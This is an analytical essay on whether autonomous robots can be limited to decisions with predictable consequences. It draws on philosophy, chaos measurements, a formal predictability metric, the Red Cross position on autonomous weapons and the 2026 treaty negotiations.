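# Can robots be restricted to decisions whose consequences are predictable?

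## What the proposal says and what "predicting the consequences" can mean

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own physical actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots on pavements and drones that follow their owners. The welding arms in car factories are mostly not autonomous. They also correct their movements as they work, but engineers have built the workplace around them and prepared responses to the variations they expect. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, distinguishes autonomous robots from other machines on this basis. An autonomous robot works under weaker assumptions about its surroundings and will inevitably encounter situations that nobody could list in advance.

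Many autonomous robots are heavy enough to hurt someone. One proposed precaution is that makers should restrict autonomous robots to decisions whose consequences are predictable.

That sentence leaves open who must be able to predict the consequences, in how much detail, and how far into the future. Arms-control discussions have run into the same difficulty. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2020) asked what it means to call an intelligent weapon "predictable" and, since predictability comes in degrees, what level of it a given use requires.

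Suppose a hospital delivery robot carries medicines and linen between wards. It weighs 100 kg and moves at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, so it could easily knock down a frail patient. It turns into a corridor and its cameras detect something its software cannot classify, a pale, low shape about a metre long that takes up most of the width. The shape could be a bag of laundry or a person lying under a blanket. The robot can push it aside, squeeze past, take another route, wait, or call a porter. Which of these does the proposal permit?

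### Three readings of the proposal

On the *total reading*, the robot may act only if every consequence of the act is predictable. On the weaker *behaviour reading*, someone must be able to say in advance what the robot itself will do. On the *harm reading*, there must be good grounds for believing that the act will cause none of the serious harms on a list, such as crushing a person or blocking a fire exit. The robot's behaviour and its other consequences may be unpredictable.

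The total reading forbids everything, because even waiting is a decision with unpredictable consequences. If the robot waits for thirty seconds, a nurse gets the medicine half a minute later, leaves the ward half a minute later, and holds up a few strangers on the way home. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), follows such a chain from a pedestrian who stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay shifts other people's journeys by seconds, some of those people conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does is then a consequence of the pedestrian stopping. James Lenman raised the same worry in 2000 with a story, which Shiller retells in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* (2020), about a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be an ancestor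 of Hitler. The total reading therefore rules out waiting along with pushing, as well as anything a human porter might do in the same corridor.

We also cannot assume that the remote effects cancel out. Greaves points out that the sum of many independent good and bad effects tends to move away from zero as their number grows, roughly in proportion to the square root of that number. She compares expected values instead. If there is no more reason to link some distant good with waiting than with pushing, the two possibilities get equal weight and drop out of the comparison, leaving only foreseeable effects. She counts even a very improbable effect as foreseeable if the choice changes its probability in a definite direction. In the corridor, a person under the blanket may be unlikely, but pushing makes an injury more likely than waiting does, so that possibility stays in the comparison.

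Philosophers dispute parts of this. Shiller thinks that remote effects fade if chance events are common enough, and *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects Greaves's distinction between cases where equal weighting works and cases where it does not. Neither objection supports the total reading. Shiller's argument depends on every act leaving a vast number of futures open, so consequences would hardly be predictable. And as Elinor Mason argued against Lenman in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), giving up the equal weighting of unforeseeable effects would mean giving up practical rationality altogether. The total reading is no use for regulating robots, because no human decision has ever met its standard.

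The other two readings remain viable, and one can hold without the other. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its exact moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the machine, but they could predict that it would play towards a win. Similarly, a hospital doesn't need to know whether the robot will pass an empty trolley on the left or on the right, so long as it hits nobody.

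Predictable behaviour also does not guarantee a harmless outcome. A robot may always push unknown objects at walking pace, but if an object is covered by a blanket, the result depends on what is underneath. Deep Blue's programmers could be confident about results because the machine excelled at a closed game with fixed rules. A hospital corridor lacks those conditions, so the chess case should not reassure us too much about robots working there.

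Engineers who ask for predictable behaviour usually set a modest standard. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), for example, defines reliability as consistency, meaning that under similar conditions the robot should either succeed every time or fail every time. Its behaviour should be nearly deterministic, but the designers don't need to prove that it is deterministic.

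### Where the unpredictability comes from

Some of the uncertainty comes from the robot's surroundings. Its cameras cannot see under the blanket, and no improvement in its reasoning will reveal what is there. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) classifies this as aleatoric uncertainty, meaning unpredictability relative to what the robot's sensors can observe. This category includes missing measurements, chaotic dynamics and mistimed sensor readings. Epistemic uncertainty comes from errors in the model, such as an equation of motion that omits air resistance. For the delivery robot, an example would be a wet floor that its braking model does not represent.

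Learned software adds to the problem. In older systems, a designer wrote down a model of the task and could inspect each part of it. Schiaffonati (2022) explains in *Explorative Experiments* that with machine learning, the designer picks a family of models, such as neural networks, and an algorithm sets the details from data, so the designer has only loose control over what the model represents. Schiaffonati gives an example from research on place recognition for autonomous vehicles. Some networks trained to categorise scenes did better than networks trained to recognise objects, and the researchers learned this only by running the experiment. A hospital that buys a robot with this kind of network cannot tell from the code how the network will classify a pale shape on the floor.

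The interaction between a robot and its surroundings can also surprise people who know both fairly well. Schiaffonati imagines a team of robots searching a building for victims after a gas leak. The rescuers can send slow robots with long-range sensors or fast ones with short-range sensors. They know exactly how the two configurations differ but have no method for working out beforehand which will do better in the damaged building. She says even designers find it very hard to foresee performance in settings only slightly different from those they tested. People make prediction harder still because they react to the robot. A visitor may step aside to let the delivery robot by just as it swerves to the same side to let the visitor by.

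The remaining consequences are later social effects, which develop over months rather than seconds. Porters may stop checking the corridors because the robot reports obstacles. Nurses may order supplies in smaller batches, which puts more robots in the corridors. Greaves's equal weighting is little help here because people have specific reasons to expect such effects, and those reasons support conflicting predictions. She calls these cases complex cluelessness and considers the problem real. A rule applied to each decision in the corridor would not detect these effects, so a hospital has to look for them by reviewing its overall use of the robot.

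### Why a deterministic robot can still surprise

Removing all randomness from a robot's software is not enough to make even the robot's own behaviour predictable. A deterministic program gives the same output whenever it receives exactly the same input, but a physical robot practically never receives exactly the same input twice. It may start a few millimetres to one side, a wheel may slip, or the light may change, and these small differences can grow.

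The standard measure of that growth is the Lyapunov exponent, written λ. If two runs start a small distance d₀ apart, their separation after time t is roughly

d(t) = d₀ · e^(λt)

A positive λ means that the gap grows exponentially and the system is chaotic, even if every step follows strictly from the one before. Nehmzow and Walker (2003), in *Quantitative Description of Robot-Environment Interaction Using Chaos Theory*, measured λ for a real Pioneer II mobile robot in a small arena by logging its position with an overhead camera every quarter of a second. λ was about 0.1 per second when the robot followed a wall and about 0.3 per second when it roamed like a billiard ball, avoiding obstacles.

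On those figures, an error of one centimetre grows to ten centimetres after about 23 seconds of wall-following, or less than 8 seconds of roaming. Purely as an illustration, if the delivery robot had the same exponents, it would travel about 35 metres in the first case and 12 in the second before its error grew that much. The roaming program was meant to make the robot move randomly, so its higher exponent may not reflect chaos alone, and Nehmzow and Walker say their results need further consolidation.

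They also found that placing an obstacle in the arena left λ at about 0.3, whereas changing the task changed λ a great deal. That should encourage anyone who wants predictable behaviour, because designers choose the task but often cannot choose the building. The finding is less informative about harm. The roaming robot's path was harder to forecast, but the robot was programmed to avoid obstacles. Someone who cannot predict where a robot will be in twenty seconds may still have good reason to think it will not hit a patient.

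### Predictability as a quantity

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which someone can anticipate "validity indicators", measurable outcomes such as task success or safety. In one of its examples, a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel to its destination. The question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, which is different from being able to explain it afterwards.

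The formal version measures *un*predictability, Q. In its simplest form,

Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is the situation (the corridor and the thing lying in it), s is the system (the robot), u is the user (the hospital staff), and V is the outcome of interest. A predictor p̂ assigns probabilities to the possible values of V, v is the value that actually occurs, and S is a penalty for the difference between the forecast and v. F_b is the set of predictors available within a budget b of data, time and computing power. Q is the average penalty that the best predictor in F_b receives, so a low Q means the outcome is predictable.

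The budget is the important part. Let V be "no contact with a person in the next ten seconds". A nurse who saw a porter drop the laundry bag a minute ago can forecast V almost perfectly if the robot pushes. The robot's own computer cannot, because it has only the camera images and a fraction of a second. An engineer with a year of incident logs does better than the computer but worse than the nurse. Q has three different values for the same robot in the same corridor, so a claim that a decision is "predictable" is incomplete unless it names the predictor.

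Limited computing power also makes determinism less helpful in practice than in principle. A fully deterministic system would have Q = 0 if every computable predictor were available, but the paper notes that finding the perfect predictor is in general intractable.

The roboticist Alan Winfield's group built a small robot that predicts the results of its actions before it acts. Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* describes its "consequence engine", which simulates each possible next action, evaluates the result, and inhibits actions that turn out badly for the robot or for others nearby. According to Winfield (2015), the engine simulates 30 possible actions twice per second, looking ahead ten seconds or 0.7 metres, and the simulator runs at about 600 times real time. Thirty ten-second simulations make 300 seconds of simulated time, which takes the simulator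 half a second, so each cycle has no time left for more simulation. In corridor trials with other robots in the way, the action it selected was sometimes to stand still, according to Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots*.

In those same ten seconds, the delivery robot travels 15 metres and passes many doors. The engine also stops only harm that appears in its simulation. If the simulation represents a patient in the corridor as a laundry bag, the push goes ahead. Failing to predict harm is much weaker than predicting that there will be none, so a restriction that blocks only decisions predicted to cause harm will allow some that a restriction requiring a prediction of no harm would block.

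A single outcome can also be unpredictable even when its frequency is well known. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The best possible forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.7 before every toss and still has an average Brier score of 0.21. This score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. More information about the coin's bias cannot reduce the average to zero.

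Suppose the hospital's records show that the robot touches a person in one of every 200 encounters with an obstacle. Managers can expect about 50 contacts in the next 10,000 encounters, but they cannot predict which encounters will lead to contact. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), another reply to Lenman, makes the related ethical point that people can have good reason to believe a pattern of action tends to turn out better even when they cannot trace its distant consequences. The robot fails if the proposal requires a known outcome for each decision, but if it requires a known and tolerable risk, the hospital can debate whether one contact in 200 encounters is tolerable.

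A good average score can hide uncertainty about individual cases, though. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance of contact at 0.5 per cent in every encounter gets a Brier penalty of about 0.005, far better than the coin's. By that measure contact is highly predictable, although the forecaster can't tell which encounter will lead to it. A useless robot can also score perfectly, such as a delivery robot that never leaves its charging bay. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* observes that a system which always produces the worst outcome has Q = 0, because a predictor that always forecasts failure is always right. The paper therefore treats predictability as something to trade off against performance.

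The paper's practical suggestion is the "validity envelope", the largest set of situations in which expected performance stays above one threshold and forecasting error stays below another. For the delivery robot, the envelope might include clear corridors and familiar trolleys but exclude unclassified shapes on the floor. A rougher counterpart in industry is a robot's operating conditions, the stated places, speeds and tasks for which it is approved. The choice of predictor can also affect who is legally responsible for an injury nobody foresaw. On the paper's account, liability depends on whether any available diligent method could have predicted the harm, even if the designers did not.

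People who accept that predicting every consequence is impossible still disagree about what to do with the robot in the corridor. Some would restrict it to decisions whose outcomes are of a foreseeable kind and have it stop or call a person in all other cases. Others would deploy it knowing that it will meet situations nobody foresaw, and manage the remaining risk. A third group would limit the harm it can do by restricting its speed, its force and where it may go, without trying to predict the consequences of each act.

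## The case for allowing only decisions with foreseeable outcomes

People who want to restrict robots can defend a demanding rule that doesn't require predicting everything. Under this rule, a robot may make a decision only if a competent designer or operator could have anticipated the kinds of outcome it might have and found all of them acceptable. A hospital would have to know that patients will be in the corridor, that the robot could knock one over, and that its brakes will stop it in time, but not which patients will be there at a given moment. Pushing the unclassified shape fails this test, because any competent designer can foresee that the shape might be a person, and the camera images don't rule that out.

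### Four premises

The argument for the rule has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The people near a robot have not agreed to take part in an experiment.
2. Some of the harm a robot can do is irreversible.
3. Whoever puts a machine into service among these people must therefore be able to limit its effects.
4. Nobody can limit effects that they cannot predict.
5. So nobody should let a robot make decisions whose effects they cannot predict.

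A volunteer in a drug trial signs a consent form and can withdraw, but a patient who passes a robot in a hospital corridor has signed nothing, and the hospital made the decision to buy it. Nobody signs a form before walking past a lorry either, but lorries have a long accident record, which legislatures and insurers have had decades to debate. No such record exists for a robot in a situation its designers never considered, so nobody is in a position to accept the risk on the patient's behalf.

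The second premise matters because people usually deal with an unfamiliar machine by letting it make mistakes and then correcting it. This works when a robot drops a tray of medicines, but correcting a robot after it breaks a frail patient's hip does not help that patient.

Under the third premise, we would hold robot owners to a standard no stricter than the one we already apply to people who keep dangerous dogs. The premise also concerns blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that society must either do without machines whose behaviour nobody can predict or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they cause.

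The fourth premise is the weakest. A hospital can cap the robot's speed and pad its bumper, which limits the injury from a collision that nobody predicted. The premise is more convincing when the damage depends mainly on what the robot hits, because then the owner has to know what it will hit to limit the damage.

### Ethical rules that a robot applies predictably

Another argument for restriction is based on trust. Alaieri and Vellino of the University of Ottawa argue in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots* that people can trust an autonomous robot only if they know its ethical principles and it applies them deterministically and predictably.

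Alaieri and Vellino divide a robot's processing into five stages: it obtains information, analyses it, generates possible actions, selects one and carries it out. Ethical principles apply mainly when the robot generates and selects actions. In what they call the top-down approach, programmers write in the principles themselves. One candidate is a list of ten rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill", "do not cause pain" and "keep your promises". In the bottom-up approach, the robot learns what is right from examples or from its own mistakes. Such a robot may change how it generates and ranks its options, and then even its programmers may be unable to predict a choice or explain it afterwards.

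Alaieri and Vellino give two examples, both programs without bodies. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter, and some of them soon got it to make racist remarks that its programmers had not foreseen. AlphaGo, which played Go against the champion Lee Sedol, made both errors and brilliant moves that its developers found difficult to explain. Alaieri and Vellino also imagine a robot that never errs. It compares a great many consequences and correctly picks the best act, but a person who cannot do the same calculation may think the act is a mistake. Without an explanation, that person has no grounds for trusting the robot.

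Trust does not strictly require explanations. Alaieri and Vellino name a record of good decisions as one source of trust, and a robot can build that record without explaining its decisions. Anyone who had watched AlphaGo play could sensibly bet on it to win without understanding its moves.

Even a robot that applies a principle predictably can cause harm. A delivery robot that strictly obeys the rule "never push a person" will still push a patient it has classified as laundry. The mistake happens at the second stage, when the robot analyses its camera images, and applying the rule strictly at the fourth stage cannot correct it. Gert's rules can also conflict. A robot that has promised to keep a secret may have to deceive someone to do so, and its designers then need a further rule to decide which duty takes priority.

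Alaieri and Vellino end by recommending a hybrid in which fixed rules predictably prevent catastrophic failures and the robot keeps learning within those rules. This restriction is much looser than their claim about trust suggests, since most of the robot's choices could remain unpredictable as long as the worst ones were impossible.

### The Red Cross proposal on weapons

The most developed version of the restriction concerns weapons and comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of armed conflict and promotes the law of war. The ICRC counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person activates it. A sensor triggers the strike when something matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of tank. The weapon need not contain artificial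 intelligence. The definition includes landmines and guns that defend warships by firing at incoming missiles.

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to government experts in Geneva, summarises the treaty that the ICRC asked states for that year. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", as well as those that target people. For all others, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration and situations of use, and require human supervision.

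The ICRC made the full legal argument later, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first issued in October 2025. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. The ICRC holds that only people can make these judgements, because they depend on context, and that people remain accountable for them. A soldier with an ordinary rifle judges the target just before firing, whereas the last human decision with an autonomous weapon is to switch it on. The ICRC therefore treats the attack as starting at that moment, and it requires the user to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful.

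Nobody can make that judgement about a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". The third of the four premises, that the user must be able to limit the effects, comes from the law of war. The ICRC's argument then depends on the fourth.

The landmine shows that the ICRC is asking for predictable effects, not just a predictable machine. A mine is about as simple and deterministic as a weapon can be. The person who lays it knows exactly what it will do when someone steps on it, but does not know who that will be.

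People are especially hard to predict in the way the law requires, which is one reason for the separate ban on targeting them. A soldier who lays down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one who is about to raise it. A wounded soldier becomes protected within seconds. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France take it as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. A user who switches on the weapon an hour earlier cannot foresee any of this, however well the weapon works.

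### What the later paper says about machine learning

In its 2021 statement, the ICRC said that machine learning would make the already difficult task of prediction harder. According to the 2025 paper, weapons that rely on machine learning in certain ways would probably be "indiscriminate by nature", and existing law prohibits such weapons.

The ICRC gives two main reasons. First, a weapon that keeps learning may change after the attack has begun and apply force in ways its user did not foresee. Second, machines in a swarm react to one another and can together behave in ways that none of them would alone. The ICRC says people can at best predict such a system through probability distributions tied to the inputs they expect, and it doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis.

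The argument about continued learning does not apply to every learned system. Engineers can train a network to recognise tanks, then install it in a weapon without letting it learn any further. The network may still be opaque, which the ICRC counts as a separate problem. The paper does not always distinguish such fixed systems from those that keep learning. Its legal analysis stresses weapons that change during an attack, but its closing recommendations list weapons "which incorporate machine learning" without that condition.

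The argument about probabilities is also incomplete, because gunners too know only the pattern in which artillery shells fall. The swarm differs because its probabilities hold only for expected inputs. An enemy has every reason to supply unexpected ones, by disguising vehicles or feeding false signals to the sensors, and a distribution measured on a test range may then be worthless. This seems to be the best reason for the ICRC's suspicion of learned weapons, and it applies to fixed networks as well.

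States must carry out a legal review before they adopt a new weapon, and the paper concludes that they must repeat it if learning changes how the weapon selects or engages targets. If a weapon learned continuously, its review would never be finished.

### How much prediction is sufficient

By definition, the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. By "sufficiently predicted", the ICRC must therefore mean a prediction about the whole set of possible strikes. If the phrase required knowing the details of each strike, the first prohibition would cover every autonomous weapon, and none would remain for the other rules to regulate. The officer on the warship can predict that on the open sea only a missile is likely to trigger the gun, without knowing which missile it will hit.

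Most of that confidence comes from the setting. Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, described the opposite case in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, a speech on the 2021 position. He imagined a weapon whose sensor responds to civilian buses because they resemble troop transports, and which keeps striking buses over a wide area while its user cannot stop it.

Some invented figures show how much the setting contributes. Let r be the number of civilian vehicles resembling the target that pass through each square kilometre per hour, A the area in square kilometres, T the time in hours, and p the chance that the weapon mistakes one of these vehicles for its target. The expected number of wrongful strikes is

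N = r · A · T · p

With r = 1 and p = 0.01, a weapon active over 100 square kilometres for six hours makes six wrongful strikes on average. The same weapon, active over one square kilometre for ten minutes, makes about 0.0017, or one in every 600 uses. The user achieves this reduction by limiting the area and time in which the weapon operates, without any improvement to its software.

The ICRC gives no figure for judging whether one in 600 is sufficient. It says that users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" are lawful, which would seem to forbid even the smaller operation, since a wrongful strike remains possible. It also says that users must be able to predict effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", which might permit it. Part of this tension disappears if states accept the ICRC's other limits, because they would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians are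 present, and r would then be close to zero. But someone has to judge whether the civilians have gone, and two armies could read the same words and set very different standards for that judgment.

On the natural reading of the ICRC's criterion, users must be able to explain a weapon's effects as well as understand and predict them. A weapon with an opaque recognition system would therefore fail, even if engineers had tested the system a million times, in every kind of weather and against every decoy they could think of, and found it extremely reliable. They could predict its results but not explain them. The argument about limiting effects does not by itself justify rejecting this weapon, because limiting effects takes only prediction. The ICRC needs two further reasons, and its paper contains material for both. Users who understand how a sensor works can tell when fog or enemy deception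 will defeat it, even if the tests never covered that case. And the law imposes duties after an attack as well as before it, so somebody has to be able to find out why the weapon struck what it did.

The ICRC is clearer than most advocates of predictability about who must be able to predict a weapon's effects. It says the reviewer must be able to predict them before the state adopts the weapon, and the user must be able to predict them when activating it. It would not be enough for the manufacturer's engineers to be able to predict a strike if the commander could not.

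### Design and use

The ICRC applies its criterion to both the design of a weapon and the way people use it. A design fails if users could not employ the weapon lawfully in its normal or expected circumstances. A weapon that passes may still be unlawful to use in some circumstances. For example, the user of a weapon that recognises a certain type of troop carrier may be able to say what will trigger it in an empty desert. The ICRC would call it an indiscriminate attack to use the same weapon near a road with civilian vehicles that could also trigger it, or to switch it on without knowing what else in the area might set it off.

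Judging both a weapon's design and its uses is better than judging only one. Many weapons are predictable at sea but unpredictable in a city, and states that judged only designs would have to allow them in both places or forbid them in both. If states judged only uses, a manufacturer could sell a weapon that no commander could ever use lawfully.

The use test also limits how far technical safeguards can excuse a commander. In the ICRC's view, a self-deactivation mechanism alone does not satisfy the duty to take precautions. If an attacker could feasibly use another weapon that leaves a person time to call off the strike, the law may require the attacker to use it.

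### What a treaty would add

A new prohibition on unpredictable weapons looks redundant if those weapons are indiscriminate and existing law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. Turkey took a similar position in September 2026, at the last session of the expert group that prepared the negotiations. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the group's references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing law and did not require constant human control of a weapon. The delegate also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

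The ICRC acknowledges that its recommendations rest on existing law and that a rigorous legal review should already lead states to many of the same limits. It asks for supervision as far as feasible, not constant control. Where supervision is not feasible, it wants a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or neutralise itself.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues for a treaty because states disagree about what the existing rules require. Each state reviews its own weapons, so a government can approve a machine-learning targeting system if it considers the system predictable enough. A treaty would give developers and commanders a common standard. Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, also wanted new rules to supplement the law, partly for ethical reasons. The clearest example is the proposed ban on using autonomous weapons against people, since existing law contains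 no general ban on this.

The ICRC also cites earlier limits on weapons. States restricted landmines in 1980, tightened the restrictions in 1996, and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, after most governments had concluded that precautions were not working. States prohibited blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had fielded them, and the ICRC counts that ban among the most successful. It adds that such bans did not stop armies from developing related technology for use against objects.

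Autonomous weapons fall somewhere between these precedents. Armies have used some of them against missiles and radars for years, but as of August 2026, according to experts cited in Al-Monitor (2026), nobody had confirmed any use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly. An early ban on that use would therefore resemble the laser case. Unpredictability is harder to ban early, because it is a matter of degree and a software update can introduce it into existing weapons. The ICRC said in 2021 that its proposals matched current military practice, which should make them easy to accept, but this will not reassure a state that expects to gain an advantage by changing its practice.

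### The negotiations of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

By December 2025, the convention's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (CCW GGE on LAWS) had a working draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), that retained a version of the predictability criterion. In one passage, the group asks states to ensure that the effects of these weapons can be "adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use". Like the ICRC, the group expects the user to make the prediction, but this passage does not mention explanation. The opaque but well-tested recognition system, which fails the ICRC's criterion, might pass this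 one.

According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states had said by August 2026 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. The chair of the experts' group told delegates that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contained elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether the instrument would be binding.

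That was the main dispute for the rest of the year. On 29 October, states in New York voted 163 to five for a resolution urging negotiations, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China was among the nine that abstained. A researcher quoted by Excélsior described China's position as deliberately ambiguous, since China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports similarly broad support for earlier General Assembly resolutions, with votes of 152 to four in 2023 and 166 to three in 2024. But a large majority has little effect in a forum that needs consensus, and the opponents in 2026 included some of the largest arms producers.

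The two sides also disagreed about the timetable. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines (IBTimes UK, *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*). When the convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda by insisting that observers speak only at the end of the session.

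The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the experts received two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, much as it had described the outcome of the previous review conference (ICRC, 2021). According to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), the main obstacle was that Russia, the United States and Israel did not want a binding result.

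These states' objections were mostly about legal form and procedure. They did not show that commanders can do without predictable weapons, or that the ICRC has drawn its line in the wrong place. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) attributes the resistance to a wish for more freedom to develop such weapons.

InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers now want a process outside the consensus forum. The 1997 mine ban came about that way, but according to the ICRC's account of it, some military powers have been reluctant to renounce mines before their potential adversaries do. A treaty on unpredictable weapons without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out some of the states most likely to build them. In the meantime, existing law applies, and each state decides for itself how much prediction is enough.

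### From weapons to civilian robots

The ICRC would make autonomous weapons predictable mainly by limiting the conditions in which they operate. A hospital can do the same with its delivery robot, for example by running it only at night in a service corridor that patients cannot enter. Under the same two tests, the manufacturer would have to show that hospitals can use the robot safely in normal conditions, and each hospital would have to show that its own corridors meet those conditions.

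The ICRC's suspicion of machine learning applies less well to civilian robots. The ICRC points out that hacking, false signals and enemy countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than machines are in peacetime. Hospital patients do not try to deceive a robot, so a test record from one ward is much better evidence about the next ward than results from a test range are about a battlefield. The legal argument does not apply to civilian robots either, because the prohibition of indiscriminate weapons belongs to the law of war. Civilian regulators have chosen milder measures. EU machinery law, for example, imposes extra checks on some safety components that keep learning but does not ban them.

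The larger difference is that weapons are supposed to do damage. An anti-tank weapon must be powerful enough to destroy a tank, so its user can protect a bus only by making sure the weapon does not strike it, which requires prediction. A delivery robot can still deliver medicines if it moves slowly and gives way on contact. The fourth premise, that nobody can limit what they cannot predict, is therefore nearly true of weapons but often false of hospital robots.

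That weakens the case for restriction, but the case is stronger when stopping does little harm. A warship's crew may die if its gun holds fire because it cannot identify an incoming object, whereas if the delivery robot stops in front of the pale shape and calls a porter, the medicines arrive a few minutes late. A hospital could reasonably accept that delay even if the chance of a person under the blanket were very small. The same rule would be much harder to accept for a robot searching a collapsed building, where almost nothing matches what its designers expected and stopping may leave someone under the rubble.

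## The case for deploying robots where nobody can foresee every situation

A robot searching a collapsed building would break the foreseeability rule almost immediately. Engineers who would send it in anyway don't claim to know what it will encounter. They think every autonomous robot will eventually face a situation its designers never considered, even in an orderly hospital, so designers should prepare robots for surprises and measure how often they fail.

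### Why designers cannot list every situation

In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) argue, for five reasons, that the engineer of a self-driving car or a hospital delivery robot cannot predict every condition it may encounter.

People keep inventing things, so a robot may encounter objects that did not exist when engineers trained it. A hospital may buy a new type of patient hoist a year after its delivery robot arrives, and may never install the update that covers the hoist. Developers also save money and time by leaving out unlikely events and relying on somebody nearby to help. A successful robot sells worldwide, so it ends up in places its developers do not know, such as a hospital where relatives sleep on mats in the corridor.

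The fourth reason is the number of combinations. Thirty features of a corridor that can each be present or absent, such as a wet floor, an open door or a child, combine in about a billion ways. A simulator that tested one combination per second would need 34 years to test them all. The last reason is malicious attack. Marron and colleagues point out that the weaknesses attackers look for are by definition the things developers did not prepare for.

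Some of these reasons are better than others. An engineer who visited that hospital would have seen the mats, and a developer who leaves out an unlikely event has already thought of it. In both cases a competent designer could have foreseen the trouble, and commercial pressure helps explain why nobody prepared for it. More money and care would shrink this part of the problem. But even with an unlimited budget, engineers could not test a billion combinations on a physical robot, or train it on a hoist that nobody has invented.

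Someone who favours restriction can reply that designers only need to foresee kinds of outcome. An unfamiliar hoist is still an obstacle, and hitting it is still a collision. This holds if the robot treats the hoist as an obstacle and doesn't mistake it for empty floor, which depends on how engineers have prepared the robot for things it cannot identify.

### Handling a surprise on the first encounter

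Marron and colleagues claim that a robot can respond well to an unpredicted event the first time it happens. They point out that people do this all the time, though not always successfully. In 2011, motorists in Japan who met a tsunami wave on the road made U-turns and drove away. Few can have practised for it, but a general habit of getting away from danger was enough. Designers can give a robot similarly general rules, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down", and define what slowing down means for each machine. A car on a motorway reduces its speed, while a delivery vehicle in a factory yard can stop at once.

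Under this rule, the delivery robot in the hospital corridor stops in front of the pale shape. It can then try to see more of the situation, which Marron and colleagues call look-ahead. If it can access the hospital's security cameras, it may find footage of a porter dropping a laundry bag there a minute earlier. It would then have the information the nurse had, and could predict the result of a push about as well as she could.

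If a robot's cameras don't show enough to identify an object, it can investigate further. Marron and colleagues imagine a large unknown object blocking a factory vehicle's narrow route. The vehicle compares its camera pictures with images on the internet and perhaps prods the object slightly to find out whether it is just an empty cardboard box. A hospital robot should be more cautious about prodding, since the object may be a patient. With a loudspeaker and a heat-sensing camera, it could instead ask whether anyone needs help and check whether the object is warm. Designers have to fit this equipment in advance, but the robot doesn't need it on an ordinary day, so a manufacturer competing on price has a reason to leave it out.

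Some robot software can record an object only as a member of a known class, so it may misclassify an unfamiliar object or fail to record it. Marron and colleagues prefer an approach from the information-systems researchers Jeffrey Parsons and Yair Wand, which lets a system record an object's properties without knowing its class. The robot could then register something low, warm and a metre long. A rule against touching warm things on the floor would protect a patient even if the robot had not recognised a person.

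Finally, the robot can ask for help. Its designers have to decide beforehand whom it calls, what skills that person needs and what information the robot passes on. A robot may fail to detect that it needs help, so Marron and colleagues want passers-by to be able to warn it and a control centre to be able to override it.

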